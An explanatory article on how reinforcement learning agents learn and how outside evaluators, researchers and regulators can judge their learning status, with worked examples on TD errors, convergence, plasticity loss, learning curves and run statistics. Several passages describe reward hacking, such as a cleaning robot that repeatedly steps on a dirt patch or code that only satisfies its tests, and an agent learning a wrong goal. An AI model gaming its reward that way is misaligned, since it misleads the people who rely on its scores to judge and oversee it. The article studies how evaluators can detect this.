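# Reporting what a reinforcement learning agent is learning to outside evaluators

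## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and who looks at it from outside

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers call the program the agent and its surroundings the environment. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent sometimes receives a number, called the reward, that scores what just happened. A learning rule makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, without anyone telling the agent which action was right. For decades, researchers tested the method mainly on games and robot control. It is now also a common stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding tools.

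A reinforcement learning agent keeps changing while it trains, which makes it hard for outside evaluators to judge. An outside evaluator, a person or organisation that did not build or train the agent, often sees only some of its behaviour or a final score. This is weak evidence of the agent's learning status, meaning what it has learned so far, what is still changing, and whether it can still learn more.

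### A cleaning robot on a grid

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) simulated a cleaning robot in a world small enough to follow by hand. The robot moves over a grid of 8 by 8 cells with a start, an exit, two patches of dirt and some vases. It gets a reward of 0.5 for cleaning a patch (once per patch), 1.0 for reaching the exit, -1.0 for breaking a vase and 0 for crossing bare floor. The robot's full situation at any moment is called its state. There are 256 possible states, because the robot can be in any of 64 cells and there are four possibilities for which patches are already clean.

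An episode is one attempt at the task, and a rollout is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards from it. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode. Many methods discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) per move, here 0.95. If the robot cleans the patches on its fourth and ninth moves and reaches the exit on its fourteenth, the plain sum is 2.0. The discounted return is 0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.95⁸ + 1.0 × 0.95¹³, or about 1.27. If the robot takes ten extra moves before the exit, the plain sum is still 2.0, but the discounted return falls to about 1.07. An outsider who gets a figure for "return" therefore needs to know whether it is discounted.

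An agent's policy is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. This robot takes the move with the best rating so far, except that with probability 0.1 it picks one of its four moves at random. The best-rated move therefore has a probability of 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%. The random moves, called exploration, look like mistakes to a viewer, and some do break vases. But without them the robot might settle for the first patch it found and never find the second.

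The ratings rest on values. A value is the agent's own estimate of the return it will get from a given situation. At the start these estimates are arbitrary, say zero everywhere, and the robot corrects them after each move by means of the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γ V(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward for the move just made, V(state) is the old estimate for the state the robot has left, and V(next state) is the estimate for the state it has reached. The terms r + γ V(next state) make up a fresh estimate for the old state, better than the one before because it contains one real reward. The error δ (delta) is positive if the move turned out better than the old estimate and negative if it turned out worse. The robot then shifts the old estimate part of the way:

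V(state) := V(state) + α δ

The step size α (alpha), also known as the learning rate, is 0.1 in this simulation. Take a robot that has already cleaned both patches and walks the same last stretch to the exit in every episode, with all values at zero beforehand:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD error on the last move | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0 |
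| Value one move from the exit, after the episode | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Value two moves from the exit, after the episode | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

In the first episode, the value of the cell two moves from the exit does not change, because the move from that cell earned no reward and led to a cell whose value was still zero. The effect of the exit spreads back one cell per episode, so it first reaches a start cell fourteen moves away in the fourteenth episode. By then, a viewer would have watched the same walk fourteen times.

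The published robot in fact stores a value for each move in each state, written Q(state, move), because it has to rank the moves. Its TD error has the same form. Larger agents have too many states for a table, so they compute their policy and values with a neural network. The network may have millions of adjustable numbers, and no single number holds what the agent has learned about one cell.

A run is one complete training of an agent from one random starting point, and the seed is the number that fixes that starting point. Hilpert and colleagues used five seeds, with 300 episodes in each run. Researchers repeat runs because agents with the same learning rule still differ. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to one rat in a maze and a fully configured algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Two agents from the same algorithm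 often begin with different random numbers in their networks, and each then encounters different data, partly because of its own actions. When Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with one algorithm on one simple maze, the best did far better than the worst, so a single good run may be luck.

A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved at one moment of training. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, trained an earlier version of the cleaning robot for 10,000 episodes and saved a checkpoint every 500. They then recorded the saved copies at work and showed people 94 seconds of video covering the entire training. Outsiders often see only a few samples from a long process, and somebody else has picked them.

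### The same scheme in language models

A language model is itself the policy. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop in which the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, an update makes highly rated answers more likely, and the changed model writes the next batch. The ratings can come from human preferences, another AI model, or an automated check, such as tests on a piece of code. When human preferences are used, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict them. This set-up is in some ways simpler than the robot's. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, one prompt with one answer makes a whole episode, the whole answer gets one reward, and there is no discounting. Using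 tools adds back some of the complexity. In *BRIDGE* (2026), a rollout alternates between text from the model and passages from a search tool, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) likewise gives one reward per rollout and scores no intermediate step, so a model that searches badly but guesses the right answer still gets the full reward.

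A single reward at the end of an answer still has to change the probabilities of perhaps thousands of tokens. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a widely used method in which the model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer is scored by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the model writes four answers to a maths problem and the checker accepts one, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The accepted answer then scores about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the accepted answer, including those in steps that were lucky rather than sound, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the rest. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every score is zero and the prompt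 contributes nothing. The calculation doesn't use V, so it produces no TD error that a developer could show to an outsider. Zhang and colleagues warn that a run may keep executing without producing dependable improvements, so a smoothly running job is also weak evidence that the model is improving.

### Who looks, and what they have to decide

A person who teaches a robot decides from moment to moment whether to correct it, encourage it, leave it alone or stop. The teacher therefore needs to know within seconds whether a failing robot is still learning, but may know a lot about cleaning rooms and nothing about TD errors. Hilpert and colleagues describe a teacher who sees a robot fail several times in a row, concludes that it is making no progress and tells it to try something else, even though the robot was learning useful information about rewards through its updates.

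Researchers who compare methods have more time, but they must decide whether algorithm A is better than algorithm B. That is a claim about all the agents the two algorithms would produce, and the researchers have only the handful that somebody trained. Patterson and colleagues distinguish these scientific studies from demonstrations, which show that an engineered system can do something impressive. Both are useful, but a reader can mistake a demonstration, perhaps the best of several runs, for a finding about the algorithm.

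For an independent evaluator of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), the size of the return matters much less. The evaluator has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate to the risks, and whether to raise an alarm. A high reward can even count against a model if it came from reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such evaluators have mostly tested checkpoints through an interface that takes prompts and returns answers, although in 2026 a few worked for short periods inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Testing a checkpoint through an interface can show what the model does at that point in its training, but it reveals little about how the model came to do it.

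Regulators decide whether a developer has met its obligations, and they often have to rely on someone else's evaluation. Charnock and colleagues give two examples of rules that depend on outside evaluators. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and SB 315 in Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A yearly audit can soon be out of date, because the developer may retrain the system the next month. Partly for this reason, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* for a running document on what a system is optimising for. They point out that a model can change while its interface stays the same, and they want the document to inform regulatory action as well as the designers'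 own work.

The wider research community decides what to believe and build on, and to do that its members need material they can test themselves, not just a final score. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) is an example of a study that uses such material. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. To test whether reinforcement learning strengthens this tendency, the study compared 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly released language model: two from earlier stages of training, 13 from steps 50 to 1,375 of the reinforcement learning stage, and the finished model. Each checkpoint was given the same 76 tasks with the same system prompt. An AI judge scored all the answers in the same way, and a second AI judge scored them again as a check.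 Because everything else was fixed, a difference in scores between two checkpoints points to a change in the model during training, and researchers could not make this comparison with the finished model alone.

All these decisions depend on what the people who train an agent should expose of its learning and how they can make it understandable to whoever has to decide. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. The cleaning robot's complete record of values is easy to expose, but no teacher could do anything with 1,024 values (256 states with four moves each) recorded after each of 300 episodes, or about 307,000 numbers per run. The robot's returns fit on one small chart that anybody can read, but that chart would show a flat line over the fourteen identical walks in the example.

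## What "learning status" means and how it differs from performance

The flat line on the robot's chart is an accurate report of its performance, meaning how well it does the task at a given moment. Learning status is wider than that. It covers five questions:

1. What can the agent do now?
2. What has it stored, including value estimates that have not yet affected any action?
3. What is still changing in it?
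4. Can it still learn, if it gets more training on this task or another one?
5. What is it learning to aim at? An agent's aim, in this sense, is the outcome its behaviour would go on producing if its surroundings changed.

Performance directly measures only what the agent can do now, but some researchers define learning by it. *REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for visualising how an agent's network changes, defines learning progress on a task as the expected return under the current policy minus the expected return under the previous one. This suits the paper's purpose of finding the training tasks that improve an agent fastest. However, an agent with a constant return then counts as making no progress, even though it may still be learning a great deal.

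### A corridor where the return never changes

In one example, an agent always walks down a corridor through three cells, A, B and C, in that order, to an exit. It gets a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 before that. The step size α is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all values start at 0. The agent updates each cell's value as soon as it leaves that cell.

As with the cleaning robot, the effect of the exit spreads back one cell per episode. In the first episode, the move out of C has a TD error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(C) rises by half of that, to 0.5. In the second, the move out of B has a TD error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and V(B) rises to 0.25. V(A) first changes in the third episode.

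| Episode | Return | V(A) after | V(B) after | V(C) after | TD errors at A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.070, 0.018, 0.002 |

The correct value is 1 in every cell. After four episodes with a perfect return, the agent's estimate for A is still less than a third of that. Learning progress, as Ao and colleagues define it, would be zero throughout.

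These values affect what the agent does only when it has a choice. Suppose somebody opens a side door in A that gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode. The agent now compares 0.3 with V(B). A copy saved after episode 2 has V(B) = 0.25, so it takes the side door and gets 0.3. A copy saved after episode 3 has V(B) = 0.5, so it walks on and gets 1. The two copies had the same behaviour and returns before the door opened.

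Psychologists met the same problem with rats. In a 1930 experiment described in Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning*, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let three groups of rats explore a maze. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only after day 10. The third group then soon did about as well as the first, so they must have learned a good deal about the maze while they seemed to be wandering. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review decades of such evidence in animals and people. They measure performance during practice, and they judge learning by what lasts or carries over to new situations. The side door is a small test of whether learning carries over.

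The corridor is artificial because the agent has no choice of moves, but something similar happens in agents that do choose. In Hilpert and colleagues' cleaning-robot simulation, the rate of reward levelled off after about 2,500 steps, while TD errors continued in shrinking waves.

### Changes that are not learning

TD errors cannot simply replace the return as the measure of learning, because they can stay large when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose the corridor's exit instead gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and V(C) is already 1, the correct average. The next TD error is either 0 − 1 = −1 or 2 − 1 = +1. Its absolute size is 1 in both cases, as large as the error in the first episode of the original corridor, when the agent still had everything to learn. The error now comes only from the randomness of the reward, which no estimate can predict.

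With a step size of 0.5, a payment of 2 moves the value from 1 to 1.5. The next error will be +0.5 or −1.5, so the absolute error still averages 1, as it does for any value between 0 and 2. If the step size shrinks over time, the value settles near 1 and the absolute error is about 1 at every visit. Somebody who watches only the size of the errors would conclude that the agent is learning as much as ever. The signs of the errors help distinguish the two cases, because positive and negative errors cancel out around the correct value, whereas every non-zero error in the original corridor is positive.

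Policies can also change without improving. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the best-rated action changed in agents that learn Atari games with neural networks. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Even late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped changing and was arguably the best possible, each update still changed the best-rated action in about 5% of states. An outsider who saw only this figure might think the agent was still learning how to play.

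### Convergence

Researchers often say that an agent has converged once its learning curve, the plot of performance against training, levels off. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) show that "converged" can mean at least two things. They use "state" for an agent's internal configuration, including its memory and all its adjustable numbers. An agent's behaviour has converged when the minimum number of states needed to reproduce its future behaviour can no longer fall. Its performance has converged when it changes only if the agent's state changes, so an agent that returns to the same state can expect the same future reward as before.

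In simple settings, an agent's behavior and performance tend to settle together. If the agent settles on a fixed rule for choosing actions from its observations, its performance settles too. Abel and colleagues prove that in more general environments, either can settle first.

Neither definition covers everything in learning status. The corridor agent always makes the same move, so a single state can reproduce its behaviour, and that behaviour has converged before the first episode, even though the agent's values have not yet begun to change. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that convergence could also be defined by what an agent is still uncertain about, but they leave this out. A report that "the agent has converged" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what has stopped changing.

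### An agent that looks random

Exploration makes performance hard to interpret. The cleaning robot takes its best-rated move 92.5% of the time, so even with perfect ratings it completes a fourteen-move route without a deviation in only about 34% of attempts (0.925¹⁴). A viewer who sees three attempts will on average see about two with at least one deviation. In the comments Hilpert and colleagues analysed, people often took such deviations as a sign that the robot was not learning.

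One remedy is to test a checkpoint with exploration switched off. This better measures what the agent can do now, but the developer has to report which setting produced the score, because the same checkpoint can score poorly with exploration and very well without it.

Switching exploration off during training may deprive the agent of variety it needs to learn. Schaul and colleagues found that their Atari agents often trained well without random moves, because the action they rated best kept changing, which gave them varied experience. When the researchers removed both sources of variety, performance often collapsed.

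### A rising score from reward hacking

Suppose the designers of the cleaning robot forget to limit the reward for each dirt patch to once per episode. The robot reaches a patch on its fourth move, steps off, steps back on and gets another 0.5. By its fourteenth move it has collected six such rewards, or 3.0 in total, compared with 2.0 for cleaning both patches and leaving by the exit. This is reward hacking, but almost any measure of learning will look good. The return rises, the values become accurate because stepping on and off the patch does yield that much reward, and the TD errors shrink as the robot learns the loop.

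Anyone who watched one rollout or saw a count of the patches cleaned would spot the problem at once, because neither check uses the faulty reward. For a language model, a similar check might be to have a person read code that passed its tests and judge whether it solves the problem or only satisfies the tests.

Correct behaviour doesn't show which goal an agent has learned either. If the exit is in the same corner in every training episode, a robot that has learned to reach the exit and one that has learned to reach the corner take the same route and earn the same return. Their policies may agree in every situation that came up in training. An evaluator has to move the exit to tell them apart.

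### A good performer that can no longer learn

Plasticity is an agent's ability to keep learning. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines it more broadly, as the environment's capacity to influence the agent. By that definition, even a language model with fixed weights would have some plasticity, because its answers depend on the prompt. Most work on training uses the term more narrowly, to mean the ability to improve through further updates. A gradual decline in this ability is called loss of plasticity.

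The corridor agent cannot lose its plasticity, although ordinary neural networks can. With a step size of 0.5, each visit to C closes half the gap between V(C) and the reward, whether in the second episode or the millionth. The agent's table of values is a simple case of linear function approximation, in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that such systems do not lose plasticity.

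*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) traces the finding to two papers from 2000, one by Smith and colleagues and one by Ellis and Lambon Ralph. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) gave an early account for modern reinforcement learning in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe two networks that both output zero for every input, one because the weights in its last layer are zero and the other because its internal units are stuck at zero. The first will adapt to new targets much more easily. To test whether real agents lose the ability to adapt, they trained checkpoints from three kinds of Atari agent for 50,000 steps each to match randomly generated targets. In most games, the later checkpoints were on average modestly worse at this.

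The effect can be far larger. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the ant did well until the first change and then worse with each new floor. An evaluator who looked only at the first 2 million steps would have seen a successful agent. Even with constant friction, the average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The researchers distinguish this loss of plasticity from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old examples. An agent that forgets may still learn new things perfectly well.

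Nobody has fully explained what causes plasticity loss. For this reason, *AltNet* (2025) uses performance as a proxy for plasticity, but this is of limited use to an outside evaluator who wants a warning before performance drops. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of random variation in a policy's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. It also notes that many metrics correlate with the loss without a clearly identified cause. A falling score may also have an explanation other than plasticity loss. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks and found that, in the most difficult noisy settings, instability in the temporal-difference (TD) updates did more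 harm than gradual loss of plasticity.

In language models, the question often comes up between supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and the reinforcement learning that commonly follows. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the best model after fine-tuning was often not the best after reinforcement learning. In one group of Llama models, the maths scores before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the scores after it. A Mistral model's score before reinforcement learning kept improving for up to four passes over the same fine-tuning examples, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two passes. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes over-trained models in which the learning rule computes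 large corrections that produce little effective change or improvement. This is weaker evidence of a general loss of plasticity than the ant gives, since a model could respond badly to reinforcement learning and still learn well in other ways. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* also points out that some earlier findings in language models came from very small networks and artificial text.

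*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. Two copies of a small language model played a simple game. One copy's answers determined its rewards, and the other copy received the same rewards in the same order regardless of its answers. Both then learned a new task with four possible targets. In all eight pairs, the copy whose answers had determined the rewards learned faster on average. On two of the targets, that copy started 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points behind but was 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead after four updates. Ranking the copies by their starting scores on those targets would have put the slower learner first.

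The twins had practised different answers, which could explain much of this. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment with 16 pairs, in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and got the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on its answers still learned a new task faster in every pair. Most of the advantage in the first experiment came from useful rewards helping that copy, not from damage to the other, so this is evidence of hidden differences in plasticity more than of plasticity loss. The models were small and the tasks were button games, and nobody knows yet how large such differences are in a frontier model.

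### Where a single number fails

Of the five questions, only what the agent can do now can be answered with one number, and only after someone has fixed the task, the exploration setting and the number of attempts. Suppose a language model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts and another in 10%. After reinforcement learning, the rates are 90% and 0%. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 30% to 45%, but the number of problems it can solve with many attempts has fallen from two to one. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds this kind of narrowing in models trained with automatically checked rewards, and attributes it to training that favours problems the model could already solve.

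Which of an agent's stored values an evaluator needs depends on the decision being predicted. V(B) predicts what the corridor agent will do at a side door in A, but predicting its choice at a door in B would require V(C). To assess what is still changing, an evaluator needs the amount of change and some evidence that the change improves anything. The size of the error alone does not show this, because the coin-toss exit and the first corridor episode both give an error of 1.

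Whether an agent can still learn depends on what it has to learn next. When Schulz repeated the first experiment from eight other starting models, the advantage averaged 3.02 points over the four targets, but it was 0.61 points on the target that reversed the earlier rule, with a margin of error that included zero. An evaluator can measure plasticity for a named task and a fixed amount of training, but the result may not hold for the next task.

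An agent's aim is the hardest part of its learning status to determine, because even a long list of scores may not reveal it. If the exit is always in the same corner during testing, a robot that has learned to head for the exit gets the same scores as one that has learned to head for that corner. Their scores differ only once the exit is moved.

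## Learning curves and shared run records

Most papers on reinforcement learning report an agent's progress as a learning curve. The curve covers only one of the five questions in learning status, what the agent can do now, but it covers every moment of the training, so an evaluator can see whether the score rose early or late and whether it ever collapsed. The same training can produce very different curves, depending on a few decisions by the person who draws them. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) examined how a selection of well-known papers made these decisions and found no uniform practice on any of them. The papers almost never gave reasons for their choices.

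### What goes into the curve

The first decision is whether to plot the returns from training itself or to pause training at intervals, switch exploration off and average the return over separate test episodes. Huang and colleagues found the second method more common and consider it more precise. Because of its random moves, the cleaning robot's training curve can stay well below its test curve even when it has nothing left to learn. But only the training curve includes the vases the robot breaks while exploring, which matters to anyone who plans to let it learn at home. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, recommends using training curves to show how the agent learned and a separate final test under fixed conditions to show how well it performs.

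The horizontal axis of a learning curve can show steps or hours. Suppose agent A reaches a good score after 1 million steps at 1,000 steps per second, which takes about 17 minutes. Agent B reaches the same score in 200,000 steps but runs at 50 steps per second, so it takes about 67 minutes. B learns five times faster when plotted against steps, but A learns four times faster when plotted against hours. Steps matter more when training wears out a physical robot, and hours matter more to someone renting computers.

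Smoothing can hide how an agent learned. Suppose a robot scores 0 in five tests and 10 in the next five. A moving average over the latest five tests turns this jump into a steady climb of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the robot later scores 0 on one test, the smoothed curve only dips to 8. Averaging over runs has the same effect. If five robots each jump from 0 to 10, but at different tests, their average climbs in steps of 2, although no robot learned gradually. Huang and colleagues found papers that had probably smoothed their curves without mentioning it. They also found that most papers that did mention smoothing gave too little detail to reproduce it.

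Many curves also have a shaded band, which papers define in different ways. In the papers Huang and colleagues examined, it could be one standard deviation either side of the mean, half a standard deviation, the full range from worst to best run, or a 95% confidence interval for the mean. Some papers didn't define it. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 4 points, a one-standard-deviation band would extend 4 points either side of the mean, a half-standard-deviation band 2 points, and a confidence interval about 2.5. A reader who doesn't know the definition cannot tell whether a narrow band means consistent runs.

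### The best run and the best checkpoint

Scores go up and down during training, so a developer who reports only the highest one can overstate the agent's performance. Suppose an agent's true score stays at 100 and each test has random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score from ten independent tests will be about 115 on average.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that this practice had misled the field. An algorithm called CURL had seemed better than an older one, DER, on a set of Atari games, but CURL's reported score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its results were far above those published for CURL, and their own experiments strongly supported DER as the better algorithm. The scores reported for another method,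 SUNRISE, were the best of eight configurations, chosen separately for each game. The researchers imitated this by giving DER a setting that had no effect and taking its best score for each game, which alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage.

Reporting the best result is reasonable in one respect, since a user would keep the best agent and throw the others away. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to pick the best policy from a training run, and notes that performance can drop even while the policy is improving overall. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that "train ten agents and keep the best" is a different algorithm from "train one agent". A batch of ten agents gives only one result for the first algorithm, so a fair test needs several batches. A developer who picks a checkpoint by its test score can also avoid the bias by testing that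 checkpoint again on new episodes. In the example, the new score would average 100.

### How many runs a comparison needs

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, plotted the same training curves from 3 seeds and from 20. With 3 seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of the training and did not show which method was better. On two tasks, the band was wider with 20 seeds than with 3 because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 differed from them, so a narrow band from three runs can be luck. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), researchers now typically report 5 to 20 runs.

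The number a comparison needs depends on the size of the claimed gain (Δ) and on how much the score varies from seed to seed (its standard deviation, σ). The usual formula for the number of runs per method is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a σ of about 5 percentage points in its own training. At that level, a gain of 5 points needs 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44 and a gain of 2 points needs 99. Almost nobody trains that many. The answer is very sensitive to σ, though. If it were only 1 point, four runs per method would be enough for a 2-point gain, so a developer who claims a small improvement should also report the variation between seeds.

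*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithfulness, then measured an effect it calls behavioural dependence. The accuracy runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness runs gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The faithfulness reward looks better on average, but a developer who had trained only once with each reward might have found either one better, and might have got the sign of the accuracy effect wrong.

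### The Atari 100k case study

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much published comparisons depended on luck. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most published results came from three or five runs per game. Researchers usually rescaled the scores so that a random player got 0 and an average human got 1, averaged the runs for each game, and reported the median across games.

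Agarwal and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times per game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and recalculated the median, to see what other papers might have reported by chance. Several published medians were far too high or too low. One algorithm, OTR, had a better published score than DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. When they compared two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm, SPR, the medians could still differ by 20%.

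The study took 18,200 runs and 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time, and few groups could run one that large. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend statistics that work better than the median when there are only three to ten runs per task.

The first recommendation is to report an interval instead of a single number, and to calculate it with a stratified bootstrap. With ten runs on each of 26 games, researchers draw ten scores at random from each game's own runs, putting each score back after drawing it, so some scores can appear more than once and others not at all. The bootstrap is "stratified" because it samples each game separately. Researchers then calculate the overall result from the 260 drawn scores and repeat the whole process thousands of times. The range left after removing the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results is a 95% interval.

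In a check against 200 runs of DER, these intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game and too narrow with three. Intervals for a single game were much less reliable, and for many games even 30 runs were not enough. An interval that includes zero does not show that two algorithms are equally good. SPR's advantage over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs per game, but it was with more runs.

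For the overall result, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The ordinary mean can depend too much on one game. In the longer version of the Atari benchmark, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on *James Bond*, which pulled their means up. The median can hide poor results, since an agent could score zero on almost half the games without changing it. The IQM also varies less from sample to sample. For SPR, going from 3 to 100 runs changed the expected median by 0.05, but the expected IQM by only 0.006.

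The last main recommendation is the performance profile, a chart of the share of runs that score above each threshold. It shows all the scores, including very good and very bad ones. An algorithm is better at every threshold if its profile is higher than another's everywhere. In practice the profiles often cross, and then which algorithm ranks first can depend on the summary number used.

### Eight runs, with one at 40

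A small example makes the differences between these statistics clearer. Suppose eight runs of one algorithm on one task score 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 40. The mean is 72 / 8 = 9, which is higher than seven of the eight runs. The median is 5. The IQM drops 2, 3, 7 and 40, and averages the rest: (4 + 5 + 5 + 6) / 4 = 5. The performance profile looks like this:

| Threshold | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 40 |
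|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs above it | 100% | 75% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

When no score is negative, the area under the profile equals the mean. The tail between 7 and 40 is 33 points long and one eighth high, so it contributes about 4.1 of the mean's 9 points. A bootstrap also shows how much the mean depends on the run that scored 40. About 34% of the resamples leave that run out, and they average around 4.6. Others include it two or three times. The 95% interval for the mean is therefore very wide, from about 4 to 18.

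If the 40 came from a recording error, the IQM should exclude it. But if it is real, and one agent in eight found a much better way of doing the task, the IQM doesn't show that. It would be 5 whether that run scored 8, 40 or 4,000. It also excludes the lowest scores, so it would still be 5 if the two worst runs had scored 0.

The IQM suits a researcher who wants to know which algorithm usually works better, but an evaluator who wants to know what the algorithm might produce needs the run at 40, because a developer can train several agents and release only the best. If the true rate is one run in eight, ten more runs have a 74% chance of including at least one that reaches 40. However, eight runs are too few to establish that rate, because a standard 95% interval for one success in eight goes from 0.3% to 53%.

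The evaluator should next test the saved checkpoint on new episodes and watch some rollouts. A lucky test score would probably drop, and the rollouts might reveal reward hacking. Neither check is possible if the developer kept only the eight scores.

### Variation between runs

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) look further into the variation that the IQM leaves out. They trained two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They argue that researchers often use confidence intervals to report variation, but a confidence interval describes how precisely the average is known, so it shrinks as researchers add runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the mean is 10 with four runs and 2 with a hundred, but the next agent's score is just as hard to predict.

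The standard deviation can also mislead, because scores rarely follow a bell curve. In one task, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO runs failed with scores near 0, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not reach them. In such cases, the mean curve falls between the successes and the failures, where no run scored.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose measuring the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a percentage of the range of possible scores. Where they could not derive that range, they used the lowest and highest returns from their experiments. In a comparison of four algorithms on 21 tasks, the average gap was about 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. The largest gap in their supervised learning experiments was 5%. They excluded another 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm did badly even in its good runs,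 because runs that all fail also have a small gap. The gap is therefore useful only alongside a measure of typical performance.

For charts, they suggest drawing every run faintly and highlighting the complete curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Each highlighted curve comes from a single trained agent, unlike an average curve.

Their percentage measures only variation between runs. They average each run's returns into one number before comparing runs, so a run that scores 500 throughout counts the same as one that scores 1,000 in the first half and 0 in the second. An evaluator would want to tell these apart, and would need to see the individual curves to do so.

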